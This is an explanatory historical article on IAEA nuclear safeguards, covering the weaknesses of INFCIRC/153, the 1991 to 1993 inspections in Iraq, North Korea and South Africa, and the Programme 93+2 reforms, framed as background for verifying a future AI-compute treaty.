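# The IAEA Additional Protocol: how it was negotiated after Iraq, which states refuse it, and what that suggests for inspecting AI computing

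## What nuclear inspectors could and could not see before 1991

The Additional Protocol is a voluntary agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It adds reporting duties and inspection rights to an older agreement that most states without nuclear weapons already have. The IAEA's board approved the model text in May 1997, after inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while under regular inspection. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have still not accepted it.

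Writers on AI agreements study this history because a treaty limiting AI training would face the same problem. A government could open its declared data centres to inspectors and run others that it never declared. States first accepted checks on the nuclear activities they declared, and the IAEA later had to ask them for the means to look for undeclared ones, so there is a record of which states agreed and on what terms.

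### The treaty and the agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary of 2022 sets out the treaty's bargain article by article. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept IAEA inspection (Article III). They keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to help one another with equipment, materials and know-how (Article IV). States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on or help others build them (Article I), and every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union),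 the United Kingdom, France and China, although France and China joined the treaty only in 1992.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon party to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. "Safeguards" are the IAEA's inspections, measurements and record checks. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. The United States need not declare any nuclear activity under the treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). All five have made "voluntary offers", under which the government lists some civilian plants and the IAEA picks which of them to inspect. The offers were made partly to calm fears in other states that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

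States outside the treaty accept safeguards only on particular items, often a reactor or fuel that a foreign supplier provided on that condition. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* lists India, Israel and Pakistan as still in this position. Before 1991, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil were also outside the treaty.

The IAEA is older than the treaty. Its Statute entered into force in 1957, and its first safeguards rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. Every member state has a seat in its General Conference, which meets once a year and can pass resolutions asking the Director General to act. The Board of Governors, a smaller body of member states, makes the decisions on safeguards. It approves the model texts, decides whether a state has broken its agreement and can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The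 Secretariat, meaning the Director General and his staff, employs the inspectors and draws the technical conclusions. An inspector who suspects something can therefore only report it to the Director General, who takes it to the Board.

### An audit of nuclear material

The treaty required safeguards agreements but did not specify what they should contain. A committee open to all IAEA members worked that out between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved the result by consensus in April 1971. The published text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), is usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The fullest account of its weaknesses is Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues' *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), a history funded by the US Energy Department and written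 largely by staff of American national laboratories. It describes INFCIRC/153 as a compromise among governments that disagreed about how intrusive inspection should be. The negotiators did agree that obtaining nuclear material is the hardest part of making a bomb, so they built a system for tracking that material.

It works much like a financial audit. The state keeps national accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium and divides its plants into "material balance areas", zones small enough to measure everything that enters and leaves. Soon after the agreement takes effect it sends the IAEA an initial report of all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. From then on it reports every change, normally within 30 days of the end of the month, and the results of each stocktaking. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's own records, measure and sample the material, and may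 use seals and surveillance equipment to make sure that nobody moves it between visits. Then comes a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last measured stock plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. If a plant began the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 40 and shipped 30, it should hold 110. If inspectors measure 109, they must judge whether measurement error can explain the missing kilogram. Under paragraph 30, the amount unaccounted for, with its limits of accuracy, is the technical conclusion of the IAEA's work in each area. The calculation does not include material at a plant the state never declared.

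Inspectors take their measurements at "strategic points", places chosen from the plant's design that together provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. Under paragraph 76(c), a routine inspection gives access only to the records and to the strategic points agreed with the state. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive plants and a week's notice for the others, though paragraph 84 lets it make some routine visits unannounced.

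The audit is meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time. The IAEA glossary defines this quantity as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of that fissile isotope. The time available for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for either material still inside spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235. These estimates assume that the state has all the other parts and plants ready.

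In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) says it is a mistake to treat the significant quantity as the least material a bomb needs, as people often do. The US Energy Department uses a threshold of 4 kilograms of plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. The thresholds depend partly on budget. The IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the 4-kilogram figure, and Moore thinks the cost makes any change politically charged.

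The amount of routine inspection also depends on what the state declares. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, paragraph 80 sets a yearly ceiling of 30 × √E person-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, measured in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, ordinary kilograms). A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive up to 600 person-days a year. The ceiling for such plants is never below 450 person-days, while for a reactor it is 50. The formulas sensibly direct inspectors to where the dangerous material is, but they use the state's own figures, so they allot no inspection to a building for which the state has declared no material.

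### Correct and complete

A state's declaration is correct if it accurately reports the nuclear material it lists, and complete if it leaves no material off the list.

On paper, INFCIRC/153 covers both declared and undeclared nuclear material. Paragraph 1 has the state accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the "right and obligation" to see that safeguards apply to all of it. Neither paragraph limits safeguards to material the state has declared. But the procedures in the second half of the document are for auditing a list of declared material. The document also restricts inspectors in several ways. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs (paragraph 8), must avoid "undue interference" in the state's nuclear activities (paragraph 4), and must keep routine inspections as few and as light as effective safeguards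 allow (paragraph 78).

Before 1991 the IAEA spent nearly all its effort checking that states' declarations of nuclear material were correct. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the safeguards text and the habits that grew up around it, and describe a "complacently narrow view" in which undeclared material was not the safeguards system's concern. They also judge that the checks on declared material worked well, since they count no significant diversion of nuclear material under a treaty safeguards agreement. That count covers material the IAEA was measuring, so it is little evidence about the rest.

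Lawyers still disagree about whether the IAEA had the legal authority to do more. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA official, defended the wide reading in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, which holds that inspectors under these agreements are there to verify the absence of undeclared material as well as what happens to declared material. *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), on the blog Arms Control Law, replied to her. The wide reading seems easier to defend on the wording of paragraphs 1 and 2, because a state could otherwise reduce the IAEA's duty by declaring less. The narrow reading is plausible because the procedures gave inspectors so little to work with beyond what the state had declared.

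### What a state did not have to report

Inspections had specific gaps, most of which a state could exploit without breaking the rules. Iraq's secret programme relied on several of them.

Safeguards do not apply to uranium mining or ore processing (paragraph 33). Full accounting starts only when uranium pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched leaves the plant that purified it (paragraph 34(c)). Before that point, the state reports imports and exports (paragraphs 34(a) and (b)), but not what it produces and keeps at home. A country with its own mines could therefore build up a stock of uranium concentrate without telling the IAEA how much it had or where.

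Even above the threshold, a state could have up to ten tonnes of natural uranium exempted from safeguards on request, along with a kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent. The IAEA glossary counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so the exemption was as large as the loss that inspectors were supposed to detect, though making a weapon from it would take a good deal of further processing. Paragraph 14 allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, once it has made an arrangement with the IAEA.

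Nobody reported equipment sales to the IAEA. The reasoning, as Rosenthal and colleagues reconstruct it, was that the treaty already forbids the export of specially designed nuclear equipment unless the material it handles will be under safeguards. A buyer with a comprehensive agreement had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, so the seller could presume that the equipment was going to a declared plant.

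Inspectors also could not see research that involved no nuclear material. This was a serious gap for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Engineers have to make rotors, balance them and run them on test stands well before they feed in any uranium, and the workshops where they do this are among the clearest signs that an enrichment plant is coming. In practice, states told the IAEA nothing about this work until shortly before nuclear material was due to arrive.

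The same timing applied to whole plants. Paragraph 42 calls for design information "as early as possible" before material enters a new facility, and leaves the deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document that the IAEA agrees with each state. Until the Board changed it in 1992, the standard clause, known as Code 3.1, set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived. Since the state decided when the material would arrive, it also controlled when the deadline fell. It could finish building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA and still be in full compliance. Even when a state meant to declare the plant, inspectors often came too late to check parts of the design that are visible only during construction.

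Rosenthal and colleagues grant that in 1970 some limits on inspection were necessary for a system that states could afford and that concentrated on the most dangerous material. Those limits became less suitable as enrichment and plutonium separation became cheaper and easier to obtain. But the IAEA also failed to make full use of the powers it had. It had a continuing right to check a plant's design against the declared one but rarely went back to do so, and it did not systematically review public information about a state's nuclear programme. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect a tacit assumption that if a state did cheat, another government's intelligence service would notice and tell the IAEA where to look.

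### The special inspection

Paragraph 73(b) of INFCIRC/153 did let the IAEA look beyond the strategic points. The agency may make a special inspection, with access to more information and places than a routine one, if it considers that the information from the state, including what routine inspections have found, is "not adequate" for it to fulfil its responsibilities.

Under paragraph 77, the IAEA must first consult the state, and it obtains extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to a panel of three arbitrators. When time is short, the Board can use paragraph 18 to decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for arbitration. The IAEA cannot force entry at any stage, but if the state still refuses and the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, paragraph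 19 lets the Board report the case, in practice to the Security Council.

The IAEA had broad power to carry out special inspections but hardly used it. Before the confrontation with North Korea in 1993, it had carried out only one, in Romania, where a new government had invited it to clear up what the previous government had done. Officials had come to see special inspections as confrontational, and thought a Director General should attempt one only with a compelling case to put before the Board. Such a case was very hard to build for a site the state had never declared, because routine inspectors did not go there, it appeared in no reports, and the IAEA had no practice of collecting evidence from other sources.

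## What was found in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa, 1991 to 1993

After a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in early 1991, the United Nations Security Council made nuclear disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to declare any material it could use in nuclear weapons and the related equipment and plants. The IAEA had to check the declaration at the sites and then destroy, remove or render harmless the banned items. Inspectors could also go to places that Iraq had not listed, because a new UN Special Commission could designate further sites. Iraq accepted these terms on 6 April.

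### How inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme

On 18 April Iraq declared that it had nothing covered by the resolution. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a chronology that Director General Hans Blix prepared for the General Conference, describes how Iraq's account changed over the next four months. On 27 April, after the IAEA asked for clarification, Iraq declared some nuclear material and facilities. Most were at the Al Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, which inspectors had visited twice a year before the war.

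The first team, 35 people, arrived on 14 May. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes a site that bombing had wrecked. Iraqi staff helped the team find the reactor fuel that was already under safeguards, some of which they had buried in farmland during the air raids. Elsewhere on the site, somebody had stripped the buildings of equipment, burned records and scattered rubble to hide the work done there. The team also visited Al Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers. The inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation.

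Soon after the inspection team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs that they had buried outside Al Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, studied the team's pictures of Al Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a curve about 0.6 per cent tighter than the uranium-238 atoms do, so they land in a separate collector. The process needs big magnets and a great deal of power. The United States had given it up decades earlier for a cheaper method, and some commentators called it obsolete. Thorne disagreed because modern computers and magnets could improve it and Iraq was not trying to save money.

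The second team looked for the magnets. Iraqi authorities refused it entry to one military camp, and when it got in three days later, the equipment was gone. On 28 June it arrived at another camp without warning. During the argument at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, much of it uncovered.

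On 7 July Iraq admitted to a substantial enrichment programme. It had explored four methods and done most of its work on the electromagnetic one. On 18 July the Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement and decided to report this to the Security Council, which no Board had done before.

Iraq still denied that it had worked on a weapon. In the IAEA Board's debate on 12 September, its representative dismissed talk of an explosive device as imagination. Less than two weeks later the sixth inspection team, acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized papers from the weapons project. Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors leave with the papers, and the team spent several days in a car park in front of television cameras. The papers included a progress report on an implosion weapon, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a nuclear core until it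 detonates. On 21 October Iraq admitted that it had built Al Atheer, supposedly a centre for materials science, partly to serve the weapons programme.

Iraq disclosed little until inspectors had evidence of it. Inspectors had long believed that Iraq had run its centrifuge programme from a design centre at Al Rashdiya before Iraqi officials confirmed this to the IAEA.

### Which rules Iraq had broken

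Much of Iraq's programme clearly breached its safeguards agreement. Iraq did not have to report other parts, including some of the largest plants, or did not have to report them yet. The table sorts the main findings, largely following how Rosenthal and colleagues match them to the rules in INFCIRC/153.

| What inspectors found | Why the IAEA had not known | Iraq's position before the war |
|---|---|---|
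| Secret laboratories at Al Tuwaitha | Routine inspection reached only agreed points in declared buildings | Breach: the work used nuclear material |
| Over 100 tons of home-produced uranium concentrate from Al Qaim | Full accounting starts only after purification | No duty to report production |
| Uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira | Inspectors had no routine access to undeclared sites | Breach: the plant was already handling nuclear material |
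| Electromagnetic enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya | Inspectors had no routine access to undeclared sites | Breach: the plant was already handling nuclear material |
| Second electromagnetic plant at Ash Sharqat | Design information was due 180 days before material arrived | Not yet due |
| Centrifuge production plant at Al Furat | Design information was due 180 days before material arrived | Not yet due |
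| Weapons plant at Al Atheer | Design information was due 180 days before material arrived | Not yet due |
| Workshops for magnets and centrifuge parts | States reported only work that involved nuclear material | No duty to report |

At Al Tuwaitha, inspectors had been checking two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, ran electromagnetic separators and extracted plutonium. They also used small amounts of material that the IAEA had properly exempted from safeguards.

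One violation took place in a facility under IAEA safeguards. France's representative told the Board in September that Iraq had irradiated 46 fuel pins there, containing about 11 kilograms of uranium, without declaring it, and had made 3 grams of plutonium. Iraq replied that the amount was trivial and the work experimental. Germany's representative answered that the IAEA might well have exempted that amount if Iraq had reported it. Routine inspection aims to detect 8 kilograms of plutonium, more than two thousand times what Iraq made, so an audit designed to find a bomb's worth of missing material could easily fail to detect 3 grams. The violation mattered because Iraq was learning to separate plutonium and had concealed it.

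Iraq made uranium concentrate at Al Qaim as a by-product of phosphate fertiliser and did not have to report it to the IAEA. The same uranium became reportable once Iraq had shipped it to Al Jesira and purified it. France listed about 100 tons of undeclared uranium dioxide and two and a half tons of uranium tetrachloride, the feed for the electromagnetic separators. The IAEA could not have noticed the gap between the two stages, because it had no figure for the concentrate produced at Al Qaim.

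Accounts differ on whether Iraq reported all the uranium it imported. Thorne wrote in early 1992 that Iraq had failed to report nearly 400 tonnes, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Rosenthal and colleagues say that Iraq properly declared the large quantities of concentrate from Niger and Portugal and did not misuse them. The difference matters because Iraq had to report concentrate it imported, but not concentrate it produced. The later account is probably more reliable, since it draws on years of further inspection.

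Foreign suppliers had sold Iraq conversion equipment, high-voltage power supplies and centrifuge parts, and no rule required them to tell the IAEA. Other governments had not found everything either. According to the UN-circulated report on the fourth inspection, Al Furat was not attacked during the war and had not previously been known as a nuclear site. The inspectors judged that it could easily have produced 600 centrifuges a year with the equipment Iraq had already bought.

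Iraq did not yet have to declare Al Atheer, but the bomb programme it served was still illegal because the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself banned Iraq from making nuclear weapons.

Canada's representative argued in the September debate that INFCIRC/153 was not to blame, because Iraq had set out to deceive. He was right that stricter rules would not have made Iraq honest. But the law did not require Iraq to report activities such as ore processing, rotor workshops and half-built plants, which tend to come early and are hard to explain innocently. If Iraq had been required to report them, it would have had to either give the IAEA a lead or tell many more lies, each of which somebody might have caught.

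### Swipe samples and intelligence

In Iraq the IAEA used two sources of evidence that it had hardly used before. One was environmental swipe sampling, which until then only national intelligence services had used. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory picks out single particles from the dust and measures their isotopes in a mass spectrometer. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so a particle with much more than that has probably come from enriched material. The laboratory tests particles one by one because an average over the whole sample could hide a few enriched ones. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed such particles, which are very difficult to remove completely from a building.

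The seventh team reported finding uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which the IAEA thought Iraq's own enrichment programme had probably not produced. Iraq denied ever having made or acquired any, and the uranium's origin was still unresolved when the team reported.

The other new source was intelligence from member states. It led the first team to Al Tarmiya and to suspicious buildings at Al Tuwaitha, the second to the places where Iraq was hiding its magnets, and the sixth to the weapons papers in Baghdad. Blix told the Security Council and the Board that the IAEA could find undeclared activity only if it used all the information it could get, including tips from governments about particular places.

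Inspectors also learned to compare sites with one another, whereas routine safeguards had treated each declared plant largely on its own. The fourth team checked whether the workshops could have produced as much separation equipment as Iraq had declared, and found that the figures agreed. According to the report the United Nations circulated, Iraq's output of uranium tetrachloride would also have been roughly enough to feed Al Tarmiya at full capacity. Such comparisons can point to an undiscovered plant, for example when a factory makes more feed than the known plants can use.

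### The tip about Al Tarmiya

At least one government had suspected Al Tarmiya before the war. Governments had also been tracking and intercepting Iraq's secret purchases for its centrifuge programme, but did not pass that evidence to the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest this may have been partly because governments could not tell from the purchases where in Iraq the equipment was going.

Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much if it had received the tip about Al Tarmiya in 1990, because Blix would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. The tip was also wrong about the technology. At its briefing in May 1991, the first team was told to look for centrifuges.

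A visit in 1990 might still have found the magnets in place, and an inspector would hardly have mistaken them for transformer parts. By the time the team arrived in May 1991, the buildings had been stripped. But a visit in 1990 would have required Iraq's agreement. Iraq hid this equipment even from inspectors backed by the Security Council, and at the first military camp a three-day delay gave it enough time to remove the equipment. A tip alone would probably have led to a refusal, or to a visit after the Iraqis had cleared the building. A refusal would at least have given the Board something to report to the Security Council, as happened with North Korea in 1993.

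### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992. The country had been running nuclear plants outside safeguards for years, so the IAEA had to check its opening declaration for completeness as well as correctness. The two most important plants, both at Yongbyon, were a small reactor and a large plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, which North Korea called a radiochemical laboratory. North Korea declared that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single run from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

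Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and swiped the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle it. The analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in several runs. Chemical separation removes the americium that has built up in plutonium, and one plutonium isotope then decays into new americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium helps show when a batch was separated. The samples could show that North Korea's account was false, but not how much plutonium it had. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed up to a full reactor core of fuel in 1989 and processed it.

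The Americans then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the processing plant. The structures appeared to be radioactive waste stores that North Korea had tried to disguise. Samples of the waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the plant had produced. North Korea refused access, saying the buildings were military and unrelated to the plant.

Blix formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea rejected the request, he went to the Board, and the Secretariat showed it the satellite images. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the members as "stunned to silence", since the IAEA had until then been wary of outside information. For the first time, the Board used its power under paragraph 18 to demand access without delay. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board found it in breach and reported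 it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but could not force it to. North Korea and the United States then negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision.

Rosenthal and colleagues count this as a success for the IAEA, whose job was to detect and report the violation. That seems fair, although inspectors did not see the waste that might have settled how much plutonium North Korea had. We can also learn little from the case about remote sites, because both suspect structures stood close to declared plants, where inspectors were already working and could collect the first samples.

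### South Africa opens its records

South Africa had also built enrichment plants outside safeguards. It joined the treaty in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement on 16 September. Four days later the General Conference asked Blix to verify that South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material was complete. A team of senior inspectors started work in November. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reports that the team spent months comparing the declaration with operating and accounting records from the years when the plants were running. The inspectors also needed access to plants that had since closed.

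They needed the old records because a stocktaking measures only the material that is there now. To find out whether anything is missing, inspectors must work out how much the plants should have produced over their lifetime. For an enrichment plant the calculation is:

product = feed × (feed enrichment − waste enrichment) ÷ (product enrichment − waste enrichment)

Suppose a plant used 50 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, to make uranium enriched to 90 per cent. It should have made about 229 kilograms of product if its waste contained 0.30 per cent uranium-235, or about 201 kilograms if the waste contained 0.35 per cent. The difference contains roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the IAEA's significant quantity. A small error in old waste records can therefore hide enough uranium for a bomb, or wrongly suggest that this much is missing.

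South Africa let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary and take environmental samples. But it did not at first mention that it had built nuclear weapons, and arguably it did not have to if it had dismantled them and declared the material. Inspectors found signs of a weapons programme anyway. They investigated a nuclear test shaft at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned facility for chain-reaction experiments just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear centre. Rosenthal and colleagues say that the IAEA's questions about these places and about discrepancies in the inventory contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose the programme.

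President F. W. de Klerk announced on 24 March 1993 that South Africa had built nuclear weapons. Von Baeckmann and colleagues count seven devices, while Rosenthal and colleagues count six weapons. The IAEA added weapons experts to its team, and South Africa let them interview former managers and workers.

Kelley (2023) took part in the inspections in both South Africa and Iraq. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, he judges that the IAEA could account for the nuclear material, though with difficulty, but lacked the skills to verify the destruction of actual weapons. The evidence was also incomplete, because South Africa had already dismantled the devices and destroyed most of the records. His first piece of advice for future cases is to keep the evidence until somebody has analysed it thoroughly.

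The IAEA eventually reached the carefully worded conclusion that nothing suggested the inventory was incomplete. Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that inspectors were still checking whether past production of low-enriched uranium was fully accounted for after they had reported on the weapons programme. South Africa kept a large amount of highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards. Kelley attributes this to other governments' trust in South Africa, which they did not extend to Iraq.

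### Legal power, information and consent

Inspectors had far more legal power in Iraq than in the other two countries, but they still needed intelligence and the threat of further sanctions to use it. The inspections also took a lot of staff time. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, counts 34 teams, 573 inspections and 5,057 person-days between May 1991 and July 1997, excluding continuous monitoring. That is more than 800 person-days a year, compared with an ordinary ceiling of 50 for a reactor.

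Canada's representative warned the Board in September 1991 not to expect such powers again. He said the Security Council had been able to agree on them because Iraq had started a war and lost it. So although the inspections in Iraq are good evidence of what intrusive access can find, they tell us almost nothing about what a government would accept by choice.

South Africa voluntarily let IAEA inspectors go almost anywhere, without a Security Council mandate. It had unusual reasons to cooperate. Its government had already given up its nuclear weapons, wanted other countries to believe that it had, and thought openness was in the national interest. Even so, it did not disclose the bombs until well over a year after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had to keep asking questions that South Africa's declaration left unanswered.

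In North Korea, the IAEA had a legal right to ask for access and good information about where to look, but the government would not consent. Kelley says that the IAEA has since "forfeited" the special inspection by not using it. The legal power is still in the agreements, but he describes the practice well. He explains that the IAEA prefers "transparency visits", informal trips that both sides can describe as voluntary. These visits avoid a public confrontation and sometimes clear up a question that a formal demand would have turned into a crisis, but they depend entirely on the government's willingness to let inspectors in.

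## Programme 93+2 and the reforms that needed no new treaty, 1991 to 1996

Hans Blix told a US Senate committee in 1991 that safeguards needed "sharper teeth". He wanted inspectors to have export data and access to places they had reason to suspect. Governments had discussed strengthening safeguards at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 1990, before anyone knew the extent of Iraq's programme. Mayhew, in *Proactive or Reactive*, thinks some reform might have come without Iraq, but that the shock won governments over. Many of them still worried about the effect on their own nuclear industries. The Secretariat therefore began with powers the IAEA had under existing agreements, which it could use as soon as the Board backed it.

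### Special inspections and early design information

In November 1991 the Secretariat told the Board that Blix intended to use special inspections at undeclared as well as declared sites. He would look for grounds for these inspections in scientific journals, export data and whatever governments had collected "through national means", which meant intelligence. A small unit reporting to him would assess this information.

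On 25 February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues cannot tell whether the Board expected few violations or wanted the IAEA to hold back even when it suspected one. The decision did not mention intelligence, although Belgium had proposed wording on it. Germany's representative said for the record that the Director General had a responsibility to use all information, whatever its source. Van Moyland (1996), in *The IAEA's Safeguards Programme '93+2'*, says the Board accepted this in 1992, but the decision did not include it. The Board accepted it in practice a year later, when it looked at American satellite images of North Korea.

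The Board also changed Code 3.1, the rule on new plants, which had let a state wait to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Secretariat wanted states to report as soon as they decided to build or modify a plant. Germany, Canada, Cuba and Egypt answered that it was hard to know so early which information would matter. India and Zaire thought the early details were trivial and expensive to collect. Brazil, speaking for Argentina too, suggested that states report in stages, and the Secretariat took up the idea.

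Under the version the Board approved in February 1992, now known as modified Code 3.1, a state sends preliminary design information when it decides to build a plant and adds to it as the design develops. It completes a full questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts and another on the plant as built at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Board also endorsed the Secretariat's view that the IAEA's right to check a plant's design continues after the plant closes.

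Iraq would have broken this rule by building Ash Sharqat and Al Furat in secret. But the Board could not impose the change. It called on states to supply the information and asked them to amend their Subsidiary Arrangements, so the new deadline could only take effect one state at a time.

### The voluntary reporting scheme

The Secretariat's next proposal, in January 1992, was much more ambitious. States with comprehensive agreements would report all their exports and imports of nuclear material, how much uranium concentrate they produced and where they kept it. They would also report exports, imports, production and stocks of sensitive nuclear equipment. Inspectors would check that exported equipment had reached a declared plant and was still in use there. This would have covered both the concentrate from Al Qaim and Iraq's purchases abroad. The Secretariat knew it needed new legal authority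 for the equipment checks, so it asked the Board to have a protocol drafted. The Board did not approve a protocol until more than five years later.

Blix soon asked the Board to put off the question of verification and to extend the reporting to all states, including those with nuclear weapons. Canada welcomed the retreat on verification, and Russia, the United States and China doubted that such checks would be worth the money. Japan opposed the equipment proposals because they went beyond INFCIRC/153 and would require significant changes to national law. France wanted at least occasional checks, and argued that reports on uranium concentrate might have prevented what happened in Iraq. Blix asked the Board how much its members would pay to be confident that the risk of proliferation was extremely small.

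They also argued over which equipment to report. The United States suggested using a list drawn up by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. Mexico objected that this would endorse the rules of a few exporters while ignoring the countries that bought from them.

The Secretariat had twice cut back its proposal by the time the Board approved a reporting scheme in February 1993. In the version Rosenthal and colleagues describe, states would report exports and imports of nuclear material, and exports but not imports of equipment. They would not report production, and the IAEA could ask about discrepancies but gained no right to visit anything. Reporting was voluntary, and the Board called the arrangement a "scheme" after China, Mexico and Algeria objected to the word "system". The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, accepted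 the suppliers' list "for reasons of convenience only" and insisted that the Board approve any later change to it.

The cuts removed a cross-check. If both buyer and seller report a sale, the IAEA can compare their reports, and a missing import report is a warning. With reports from the seller alone, the IAEA can still learn that a country has bought centrifuge parts, but only if the seller chooses to take part and the parts are on the list. The list did not include "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

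### Ideas from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, opened for signature in January 1993. Governments had negotiated its inspection rules by consensus, so the Secretariat hoped that they would accept similar rules for nuclear inspection. In February Blix suggested five borrowings:

- access to places and records beyond those in existing safeguards agreements
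- easier collection of samples
- automatic acceptance of inspectors whom the Board had approved, with a right to object later
- multiple-entry visas
- the right of inspection teams to use their own communications equipment

Most developing countries that spoke were against them.

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts who advised Blix, went further in April 1993. It recommended that the IAEA base its procedure for investigating suspect sites on the convention's rules, including "managed access". Managed access lets a host protect secrets, for example by covering equipment, while inspectors still get an answer to their question. India replied that the convention was too new to copy, and Algeria and Mexico said that it dealt with a different field. The United States supported the recommendation.

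The advisers also recommended environmental sampling and wider use of public information. Germany worried that the IAEA would come to look like an "international police force". Most Board members agreed with Blix that somebody first had to work out the cost and legal basis of the proposals.

### Programme 93+2

The Secretariat set up a programme to do this, and the Board took note of the plan in December 1993. Mayhew attributes the name Programme 93+2 to that date and the programme's two-year mandate, while Van Moyland attributes it to the deadline, the treaty conference of April and May 1995. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members were to decide at that conference whether to extend it. They had an obvious interest in showing by then that the IAEA could detect another secret nuclear programme like Iraq's. The conference's statement of principles called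 for a greater capability to detect undeclared nuclear activities.

The programme had a manager, six task officers and staff from the legal and external relations divisions. They calculated the cost of the existing system, looked for savings, tested environmental sampling, and studied closer cooperation with the national authorities that account for states' nuclear material. They also worked on analysing information and training inspectors. They were to combine all the results into one proposal.

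To analyse information better, the team charted every known route to weapons material and then to a weapon, with the signs each step might leave. The United States also wanted states to report dual-use work, such as advanced laser research and tests of high explosives, because a secret programme could easily develop around it. France complained that collecting data would become an end in itself. India found the chart impressive but warned that governments could abuse the system by feeding it intelligence.

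The programme's other aim was to cut the cost of inspection, which gave some governments an important reason to support it. The IAEA's budget had not grown since 1985, although the agency had much more to inspect. Routine inspections took place where states had declared nuclear material, so inspectors spent a great deal of time in Germany, Japan and Canada, which few people suspected of building bombs.

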